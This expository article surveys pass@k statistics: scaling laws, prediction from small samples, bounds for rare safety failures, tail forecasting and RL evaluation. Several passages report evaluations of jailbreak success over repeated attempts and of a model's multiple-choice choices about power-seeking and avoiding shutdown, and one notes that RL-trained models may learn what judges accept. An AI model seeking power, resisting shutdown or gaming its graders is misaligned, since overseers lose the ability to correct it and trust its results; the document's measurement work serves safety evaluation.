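With k sampled responses, a model will almost certainly solve a problem if its success rate per response is many times larger than 1/k, and will probably fail if the rate is much smaller. The overall failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with success rates below about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is about 1/k.

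Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems, meaning their concentration at each success rate, is approximately C × pᵇ⁻¹ for positive constants b and C. Then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the curve follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form. The exponent therefore depends only on the very hard problems, and the easier ones have no effect on it.

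An even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.5, a model might have a success rate below 1 in 10,000 on 1% of the problems. The failure rate would be about 0.89/√k, so halving it would take four times as many responses. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived a power law by assuming that failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. Levi's fits to the data from Brown and colleagues gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that value, halving the share of solvable problems still unsolved takes about seven times as many responses.

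Levi also considered the explanation that attempts are correlated, which makes k responses equivalent to fewer than k independent ones. It also fitted the curves well at large k, so the curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Variation in difficulty is the more natural one because Brown and colleagues drew their responses independently.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by plotting each problem separately, and found the expected exponential decline. The check is weaker than it looks if they used the formula for counting groups, because c and n then determine a problem's whole curve, which is close to exponential whatever order the successes came in.

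The theorem also explains exceptions to the power law. In data on repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards, most failure rates followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B's fell faster because no request in the test had a success rate close to zero. On any finite benchmark, a power law can hold only over a limited range of k, because the hardest solvable problem eventually accounts for nearly all remaining failures and the decline becomes exponential. If the model cannot solve some problems at all, the failure rate levels off above zero.

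Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear so often because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

### Predicting large budgets from small pools

The unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k responses per problem, so measuring pass@1000 directly takes at least 1,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of predicting pass@1000 from far fewer responses.

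Log-log regression estimates pass@k for every k up to n, fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, and extends that line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, because they all come from the same responses, and that some are noisier than others. The trend at small k can also differ from the trend at large k. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A power law through the failure rates at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts 0.002 at k = 1,000, while the true value is 0.013.

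The discretised beta fit, which Schaeffer and colleagues introduced, models the spread of success rates instead. It sorts problems into bins by their observed success rate c/n and finds the beta distribution that best matches the number of problems in each bin. The bins are necessary because many hard problems have no successes in a small pool, and a beta distribution cannot be fitted directly to rates of exactly zero. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the relative error of regression. Kazdan and colleagues found that it overestimates the number of problems with success rates near zero. The excess was large when they simulated 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems with evenly spread success rates.

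The beta-binomial fit avoids the bins. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and calculates the probability of seeing c successes in n attempts at a problem drawn from that distribution. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts for all the problems most probable. The prediction is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to one. For whole-number k, the ratio is the product of (β + j) / (α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. With α = β = 1, success rates spread evenly and the product is 1/(k + 1), as before. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the average success rate is 0.2, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.61, a pass@100 of 0.87 and a pass@1000 of 0.96. At large k, the failure rate falls as k to the power −α.

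Kazdan and colleagues combine this fit with dynamic sampling, which gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts. If a model solves an easy problem on the first attempt, that problem gets no more attempts until the model has solved every other problem at least once.

They justify this with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the evaluator already knew the success rates, the ideal number of attempts at each problem would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for k = 1,000, the problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 tries should each get the most attempts. The beta-binomial formula allows a different number of attempts for each problem, so the uneven allocation does not invalidate the fit.

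Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on existing records of 10,000 responses to each of 100 to 200 problems per benchmark, covering competitive programming, mathematics and safety. For their main comparison, they gave each method 10,000 responses in total, about 50 to 100 per problem, and compared its predictions with the results from the full records. They examined budgets up to 1,000.

The beta-binomial fit with dynamic sampling came closest to the true curves across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The discretised beta fit consistently underestimated pass@k at large budgets. Log-log regression sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues' version of the regression fits pass@k itself as a power of k, which can grow without limit. The law of Brown and colleagues applies to −log(pass@k) and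 cannot predict pass rates above 100%, so this failure does not count against it.

Only the beta-binomial fit used dynamic sampling, so the comparison changed both the fit and the sampling method. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the benefit of dynamic sampling on the real data, so they simulated 64 problems with evenly spread success rates, 256 responses in total and a budget of 1,000.

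| Method | Mean squared error, equal attempts | Mean squared error, dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |
| Discretised beta | 0.030 | 0.0026 |

Most of the gain in this simulation comes from the fit, and dynamic sampling adds less. The setting favours both methods, because an even spread is a beta distribution. Dynamic sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. It makes little difference when most problems are hard, because the attempts spread almost evenly anyway.

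In another simulation, half the problems had a success rate of 0.3 and half were impossible, so pass@k could never exceed 0.5. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the beta-binomial fit overestimated pass@k, because a few failures are not enough to tell an impossible problem from a hard one. Dynamic sampling concentrated attempts on the impossible problems, which lowered the estimate much faster.

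### What a small pool cannot determine

All these predictions assume a shape for the distribution of success rates. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, without this assumption, counts of how many problems had each number of successes in n responses generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited supply of problems.

Suppose one model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another model has a rate of 0.211 on half the problems and 0.789 on the rest. With three responses per problem, each possible number of successes, from 0 to 3, occurs on about a quarter of the problems for both models. An evaluator who sees only these counts cannot tell the models apart, however many problems the benchmark has. Yet the models' failure rates differ greatly when they get more responses per problem.

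| Budget k | Failure rate, even spread | Failure rate, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00000000002 |

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of each number of successes in three attempts depends only on p, p² and p³. With three attempts per problem, we can therefore estimate only the averages of these three powers across problems. The chance that ten attempts all fail depends on powers up to p¹⁰, so three attempts per problem are not enough to determine it. New problems usually improve the estimate of an average score more than repeated responses do, but here they cannot replace the extra attempts per problem.

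Singh and Singh calculated how uncertain the failure rate at k = 1,000 would be on the benchmarks from Brown and colleagues if each had an unlimited number of similar problems. The table gives the range of failure rates consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 responses per problem. The last column comes from the success rates observed in 10,000 responses.

| Model and benchmark | Range with 16 responses | Range with 64 responses | Observed value |
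|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.0009–0.168 | 0.066–0.068 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.00003–0.076 | 0.031–0.032 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 0.50–0.78 | 0.713 | 0.713 |

Going from 16 to 64 responses removes nearly all the ambiguity in these cases. Real benchmarks can't reach this precision because they have too few problems, which makes the counts noisy. For the first row, Singh and Singh also simulated evaluations with 16 responses to each of 128 problems. A guaranteed 95% interval for the failure rate, which uses only the share of problems without a success, typically ran from nearly zero to 0.42.

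They also checked the beta-binomial fit using 64 responses per problem and the same assumption about the number of problems. It overestimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by 33% and 43% on the two MATH configurations, and by 6% on CodeContests. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.00001, when the best estimate was 0.0021. Llama 3 70B had solved one GSM8K problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. A smooth beta curve that matches the many easy problems gives almost no probability to such an extreme outlier. The predicted pass rate is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but the predicted failure rate is too low by a factor of about 200.

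Even if 10,000 responses to a problem are all wrong, the model's success rate on it may be very small rather than zero. Llama 3 70B failed all its attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. If its success rate on these problems is exactly zero, the failure rate at k = 1,000 is 0.713. If its success rate on each of them is 1 in 20,000, and the other problems get a similarly small adjustment, the failure rate is 0.678.

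Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates for budgets up to n. For larger budgets, they recommend reporting the range consistent with the data and stating that any fitted prediction depends on the model used for the fit.

### When no response shows the behaviour

Evaluators often want to show that something does not happen, for example that a model never gives harmful advice. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of responses, n independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

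p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 responses without the behaviour, the bound is about 1%, so the evaluation cannot exclude a rate slightly below 1%. Even a behaviour with a rate of exactly 1% would go unseen in 4.9% of such tests. A user who sends 1,000 requests would almost certainly encounter a behaviour with that rate, so zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a pass@1000 anywhere between 0 and more than 99.99%.

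Safety benchmarks are often too small to detect rare behaviours. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, one pass through the 313 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark would produce no harmful responses 73% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing them below 5% takes more than 2,995 requests. The largest test suite in the review had 2,100 requests, and seeing no harmful responses on it gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the model's rate of harmful responses.

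A clean result provides no evidence that the rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact interval then has a lower limit of zero. Getting a useful lower limit for a very rare behaviour can take an impractical number of responses. One alternative is importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws more of the cases that are likely to show the behaviour, then gives each of them less weight to estimate how often the behaviour occurs under normal use.

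### Forecasting rare behaviour across many prompts

A model in public use receives many different prompts, and a small evaluation may miss the few most likely to cause trouble. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for estimating how bad the worst prompt will be. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it will show a given behaviour. Evaluators can estimate this probability even when a single response to each prompt doesn't show the behaviour.

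The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability q of every test prompt and converts it into a score, −log(−log q), which increases with q. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts, the evaluator extends the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts the score at that point back to a probability.

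This is equivalent to assuming that −log q for the worst prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose −log q is 10 for the top 1 in 100 prompts (a probability of 0.00005) and 7 for the top 1 in 1,000 (0.0009). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log q by 0.7, so the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 is 7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 3.43, a probability of 0.03. A behaviour that looked negligible in the evaluation would appear in about 1 in 30 responses to the worst of 100,000 prompts.

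The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms, and Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in later use, and that the evaluation is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Since only ten scores determine the line, another set of test prompts can give a noticeably different forecast.

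Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases and the extreme-value method in 34%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can give developers false confidence.

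They then repeated the test with sampled responses, which is closer to what users experience. They drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and measured the fraction that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

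In another experiment, the researchers used ordinary system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model) rather than harmful requests. They generated 100,000 of these prompts for roles such as sales or medical assistant, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the evaluation had reached 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

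The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk, because small probabilities add up across prompts. If users send N different prompts once each, the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all the prompts, where q is each prompt's chance of producing it. This is equivalent to pass@k with a new prompt for every attempt. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues estimated this total risk by drawing elicitation probabilities from the observed distribution and the extended tail. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

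*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the chance that at least one of N future prompts will have an elicitation probability above some threshold. If a share F of prompts is below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fᴺ. With F = 0.9999 and 10,000 prompts, it is also 63%. The test used 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 requests 25 times each, with 30% for evaluation and 70% representing later use. If versions of the same request appeared in both sets, forecasting was probably easier than it would be with new requests.

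*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, rather than changing the forecasting method, so that extreme-value forecasts of the model's worst risk scores become more accurate. This makes failures easier to anticipate, but not necessarily less frequent.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, because checking them against billions of prompts would be too expensive. In one of their applications, the method tended to overestimate slightly, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. They also did not test prompts that change over time. Users who adapt their requests to a model's responses could produce a worse tail than an earlier sample of prompts would suggest.

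## Does success over many attempts show that a model is better?

The ranking of two models can change with the number of attempts k, because pass@k measures different things as k grows. At k = 1, it measures how often a model solves each problem. At k = 256, a problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts counts about as much as one it solves in 95%, so the score mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

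This difference is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which software checks a model's answers to many problems and adjusts the model to make successful kinds of response more likely. RL usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it solve the same problems more often.

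### Comparing a model before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up or overtook them. They argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

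Which of two models scores higher can depend on the number of attempts. As a made-up example, suppose each attempt by a model succeeds with probability 0.3 on half the problems in a benchmark and 0.02 on the other half. Training raises the 0.3 to 0.9 but lowers the 0.02 to 0.005.

| Budget k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.524 |
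| 100 | 0.934 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks once, but the original is better for someone who can check 100 responses. At 1,000 attempts the two models are almost equal, although their success rates on a single attempt differ on every problem.

The pass@k curves of real models can cross at much smaller budgets. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications, exact statements of what a program must do, in the formal language Lean. In a side experiment, they trained a small model to imitate the token probabilities of a larger one. On the easier problems of a public benchmark, the small model's pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, while its pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. Its responses had become more alike. On the researchers' own test problems, the share of problems with near-duplicate responses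 rose from 0.3% to 40.7%.

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. With 128 responses sampled per question, both trained models stayed ahead of their starting versions at every budget tested up to 64 attempts, on coding and on competition mathematics. The researchers then sampled 1,024 responses per problem from the 7B model on a recent part of LiveCodeBench. The trained version led by about 10 percentage points at every budget from 1 to 1,024 attempts.

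If RL had only made the same problems easier, the original model should have begun to close this gap. The evidence is weakest at the largest budget, 1,024 responses. For smaller budgets, the researchers averaged over 100 random selections from the pool, but the pool has only one possible selection of 1,024, so each problem contributes either 0 or 1 to the result at that budget.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues also found a lasting lead for the model trained with RL. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then applied RL, and tested both versions on 300 problems. The version with RL reached 96.3% at k = 256, against 85.7% for the version without it. The RL version had already reached 88.2% at k = 8, so the version without RL would need more than 32 times as many responses to match that score.

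The researchers drew 64 responses per problem from the starting model and 32 from the RL model, then drew more from each model only for problems it had not yet solved. Stopping after a success does not bias the result at k = 256, which depends only on whether the first success comes within 256 attempts. However, each result from k = 64 upwards uses a single run of attempts per problem, so it is noisier than the averaged estimates at small k.

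The starting model's score was still rising at the largest budget. It rose by 5.8 points when the budget doubled to 64, by 4.3 points at the next doubling and by 2.7 points at the last. If each later gain shrank by the same proportion as the last one did, the model would gain fewer than 5 more points and level off at about 90%. Three gains are not much evidence for that forecast, and a few very hard problems could keep the score rising for much longer.

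The order of training may matter too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it on GSM8K at budgets of 1, 8 and 32 responses. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, then RL. In that order, fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied RL directly, both measures rose.

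Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left RL little to discover. But once the model had been trained on about 10 billion tokens of general text, direct RL gave about the same pass@8 and pass@32 as the usual sequence of fine-tuning and then RL. RL seemed to widen the model's abilities when pass@32 started low and to narrow them when it started high. The direct comparison also changed the prompt, which included eight worked examples for the untrained model and none for the trained one. Training order cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen, Yang and colleagues also applied RL after imitation and found no narrowing.

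Lin, Fang and Yan found in *Steepest Paths First* (2026) that the choice of prompt can account for most of an apparent gain at large k. They applied RL to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that can write out long reasoning before it answers. Their training prompt contained an empty reasoning block, which suppresses the long reasoning. They drew 256 responses to each of 250 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, with long reasoning suppressed and with it allowed.

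| Model and prompt | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, reasoning suppressed | 25.8% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| After RL, reasoning suppressed | 62.9% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Before RL, reasoning allowed | 61.4% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| After RL, reasoning allowed | 68.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

With reasoning suppressed, RL seems to add 37 points at k = 1 and 3.2 at k = 256. With reasoning allowed for both versions, it adds 7.2 points at k = 1 and 0.4 at k = 256, which is one problem out of 250. Much of the apparent improvement came from reasoning, which the original model already did when allowed. These results come from one 100-step training run, and scores near 93% leave little room for a difference at large k.

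Lin and colleagues also showed that training can raise pass@1 but lower the success rate over more attempts. They rewarded the model for repeating the answer it had given most often before training, which was correct for about 63% of the problems. On 512 test problems, the trained model's pass@1 was 16.9 points higher than the original model's, but its pass@32 was 4.9 points lower.

One training run can widen a model's abilities on some tasks and not on others. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 107 million parameters, on artificial stories about people, their relatives and the objects they exchange. They tested four kinds of reasoning and accepted a response only if its whole chain of reasoning was right. For three kinds, the gains in pass@1 and pass@128 were similar. For analogies, in which the model applies the relation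 between one pair of people to another pair, pass@1 rose a lot but pass@128 barely changed. At difficulty levels not included in the training, the model became worse at working backwards to a missing event than it had been before RL.

Standard RL maximises the average reward of single responses, so it doesn't specifically target pass@k. If a problem's success rate p rises slightly, pass@1 rises by the same amount, and pass@k rises by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that amount. For k = 8, this multiplier is 7.5 at p = 0.01 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5. A developer optimising for eight attempts should therefore put far more training effort into the harder problem.

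Some researchers train on pass@k or max@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a response credit only for the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others, then subtracts a baseline from this credit to make training less noisy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, relative to an earlier method with the same objective. It also did better than a standard RL method. Whether RL increases the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends partly on what the developer rewards.

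### Problems "lost" and "gained"

Some researchers sample responses from the original and trained models, then call a problem "gained" if only the trained model solved it and "lost" if only the original did. For example, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that after RL, a 7B model could solve 30 problems in one part of LiveCodeBench and 23 in another that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts.

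Zero successes in 64 attempts does not mean that a model cannot solve a problem, so two identical models can differ by luck. If both have a success rate of p, the probability that the first solves the problem within k attempts and the second does not is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × (1 − p)ᵏ

and the probability of the reverse is the same. The table gives the results for two identical models with 256 attempts each.

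| Success rate per response | Both solve it | "Lost" | "Gained" | Neither solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 17% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 52% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 85% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an evaluator tested the same model twice on 100 problems, with 64 attempts per problem and a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the second test would show about 20 problems lost and 20 gained. These shares are highest, at 25% each, when the model has an even chance of solving a problem within k attempts. That happens at a success rate of about 0.69/k, which is 1.1% for 64 attempts and 0.27% for 256. With enough additional responses, the model would almost always solve those problems, but the same uncertainty would arise for problems with lower success rates.

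Lin and colleagues picked 50 hard problems that the original model, with its reasoning suppressed, had failed in all of its first 64 attempts. In its next 192 responses to the same prompts, the model answered 48% of the problems correctly at least once. An evaluator who stopped at 64 attempts would have classed all 50 as unsolvable for the model.

When two identical models are compared, each solves on average the same number of problems that the other misses, so an evaluator needs both counts to distinguish improvement from luck. Wang and colleagues report both. Within 256 attempts per problem, both versions of their model solved 256 problems, the RL version alone solved 33, the starting model alone solved 1, and neither solved 10. If the versions were equally good, each of the 34 problems that only one version solved would be equally likely to be solved by either, and a split at least this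 uneven would occur about 4 times in a billion. RL clearly made the model more likely to solve these problems within 256 attempts, but the starting model might still solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

The comparison must also give both models the same number of attempts. Suppose two identical models each have a 1% chance of solving a problem on any attempt, and one gets 64 attempts while the other gets 32. In 34% of tests, only the model with 64 attempts will solve the problem, and in 14%, only the other will. Had Wang and colleagues stopped at their initial pools of 64 and 32, this effect would have favoured the starting model.

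If one model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, the other must succeed at least six times in 64 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. With hundreds of problems, some will pass this threshold by chance, so the evaluator needs a stricter one. To estimate how many changes luck alone produces, the evaluator can draw a second pool of responses from the original model and count the problems gained and lost relative to its first pool. Fresh responses from both models to the problems on which they differed can then show which differences remain.

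### Right answers from guesses and faulty reasoning

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when a model has more attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many evaluators use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. Its chance of being right at least once is 6% over 64 attempts, 23% over 256, and 64% over 1,024.

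*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) tests a baseline that guesses the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set without reading the problem. A problem counts as solved if the right answer is among the k guesses. The paper compares this baseline with model responses that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*, using 1,000 responses for each of 128 MATH problems. It also tests a mixture of 10 model responses and 990 common answers per problem.

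| Method, k = 1,000 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 responses from Llama 3 70B | 97% |
| 10 responses from Llama 3 70B, then common answers | 91% |
| Common answers only | 73% |

Yona and colleagues measure what the model adds by dividing its lead over the baseline by the baseline's failure rate. For Llama 3 70B, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.89, so the model closed 89% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. All the Pythia models scored below zero, meaning that the baseline, a fixed list of answers, did better. Pythia 160M's pass@k of 57% at 10,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence of its ability in mathematics.

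The baseline has an advantage over the models because its list always contains a thousand different answers, while a thousand independent responses may contain only a few. It also uses the benchmark's own training set. A model that loses to the baseline might still be using information in the problem, but a high pass@1000 cannot show that it is. The baseline works best when answers are short and come from a small set. On factual questions, where the researchers listed common answers to the same type of question, the list overtook the models when k was large enough.

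Chen, Yang and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench for their test with 1,024 attempts partly because its answers are hard to guess. A program has to pass a set of tests, and few random programs do. Checkers can still make mistakes, and more attempts create more chances for one. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect responses, a model that never succeeds still gets a pass@k of 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With k = 256, that is 23% for f = 0.1% and 92% for f = 1%.

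This risk applies to the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who accept a specification if it passes tests and satisfies language-model judges. People reviewed a sample of 100 accepted outputs from the trained models and confirmed 90. The researchers also used the same kinds of check as the reward in RL, so the trained model may have learned what the judges tend to accept. On a separate benchmark with reference specifications, RL raised the 27B model's pass@1 from 57.3% to 91.9%, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

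A stricter approach is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Yona and colleagues checked the reasoning behind ten correct answers from Pythia 12B, the best of the models that lost to their baseline, and found it was wrong in nine. In a problem about two cyclists, for example, the model invented a figure of five hours and still reached the correct distance.

For their 50 hard problems, Lin and colleagues had a larger model judge the reasoning in the 192 fresh responses. They counted a problem as properly solved only if at least one response had both the right answer and valid reasoning.

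| Model and prompt | Right answer at least once | Right answer with valid reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL, reasoning suppressed | 48% | 16% |
| After RL, reasoning suppressed | 64% | 52% |
| Before RL, reasoning allowed | 60% | 50% |
| After RL, reasoning allowed | 66% | 60% |

With its reasoning suppressed, the original model often reached the right answer without a sound argument, so checking only answers understates the improvement. Checking the arguments too raises the measured gain from 16 to 36 points. When both versions are allowed to reason, the gain is only 10 points (95% interval 0 to 20), too uncertain to show that the versions differ. Lin and colleagues argue that the difference between the two checks may reconcile Yue, Chen and colleagues, who found that original models catch up when only answers count, with Wen and colleagues (2025), who found lasting gains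 when the reasoning also had to be valid. The judging model can also make mistakes, and with 192 responses per problem it has many chances to approve a bad argument.

A second study suggests that right answers with poor reasoning are common on difficult problems. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, took 195 geometry problems for which at least one of 16 responses gave the correct number. For each, they picked a high-scoring response with that number and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported its argument, without revealing whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 approved 12 of the 195 arguments, rejected 181 and was unsure about 2. Human reviewers checked 20 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

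The figure of 12 out of 195 does not estimate how often the model reasons correctly, because the researchers examined one selected response per problem. About 12% of the rejections involved facts about the diagram that the written description did not fully specify, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict in some cases. Even if all of those rejections were mistakes, GPT-5.4 would still have rejected about four-fifths of the arguments.

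### Having the right answer and choosing it

A set of responses can contain the right answer without the user knowing which one it is. Yue and Qu measured this selection gap on 441 hard geometry problems. They sampled 16 responses per problem from a 7B model and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a response is correct. They compared several ways of choosing one answer from the same 16 responses.

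| What the evaluator measures at k = 16 | Score |
|---|---|
| Average single response | 24.2% |
| Most common answer | 33.6% |
| Answer with the highest verifier score | 36.5% |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 38.0% |
| Right answer anywhere in the set (pass@16) | 68.9% |

The gap grew with the number of responses. From 8 to 16 responses, pass@k rose from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the weighted vote went from 37.87% to 37.99%. More sets contained the right answer, but the weighted vote chose it barely more often. Majority voting on Brown and colleagues' MATH responses had shown the same pattern.

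This is because the right answer is usually rare on the newly solved problems. Yue and Qu grouped the problems by how often the right answer appeared among the 16 responses.

| Right answer appears | Highest score chooses it | Weighted vote chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Twice | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three times or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

A weighted vote can reject a response that the verifier rates highly. In most of the runs, each response's weight was the square of its adjusted verifier score. Suppose one correct response scores 0.9, and four wrong responses give the same wrong number and score 0.5 each. The correct answer gets 0.9² = 0.81 and the wrong one gets 4 × 0.5² = 1.00, so the wrong answer wins. The same method favours the correct answer when many responses give it.

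Choosing the highest score avoids this problem, but each additional response is another chance for a wrong one to outscore the right one. When the right answer appeared once, the verifier ranked it first about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a random ranking.

Stronger models helped only partly. A generator with 14 billion parameters raised pass@16 by 2.8 points but the accuracy of the weighted vote by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. On an older set of 184 hard problems, replacing the 7B verifier with a 32B one raised selection accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, still well below the pass@16 of 79.4%. The researchers also tried other training objectives for the verifier and groups of several verifiers, but none consistently closed the gap between selection accuracy and pass@16.

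An available check may not measure what the user wants. Wang and colleagues gave their 27B model up to 16 calls to write a specification for each of 75 contest problems. Sixteen independent attempts included an acceptable specification for 61.3% of the problems. When the model instead revised its previous attempt using messages from both the compiler (the program that checks whether Lean code is well formed) and the judges, it succeeded on 82.7%. With compiler messages alone it succeeded on only 44.0%, because it stopped at the first specification that compiled, even if that specification described the wrong problem. Since revising with both kinds of messages did much better than 16 independent attempts, pass@16 is not an upper limit on what 16 calls to a model can achieve.

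If users receive one automatically selected answer, the fair way to compare models is by the accuracy of that answer, with the same selection method and number of responses for each. A model with a higher pass@k may have lower accuracy on this measure. In one exploratory test on 81 problems, Yue and Qu mixed responses from two models, and pass@16 rose from 80.3% to 81.0% while the accuracy of the best selection method fell from 59.3% to 57.9%.

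### The best of k scores

For graded tasks such as writing, evaluators can estimate max@k, the expected best score among k responses, much as they estimate pass@k. Takashiro and colleagues use this kind of estimate in training. They take the highest score in each group of k responses from a larger pool and average these scores over all the groups.

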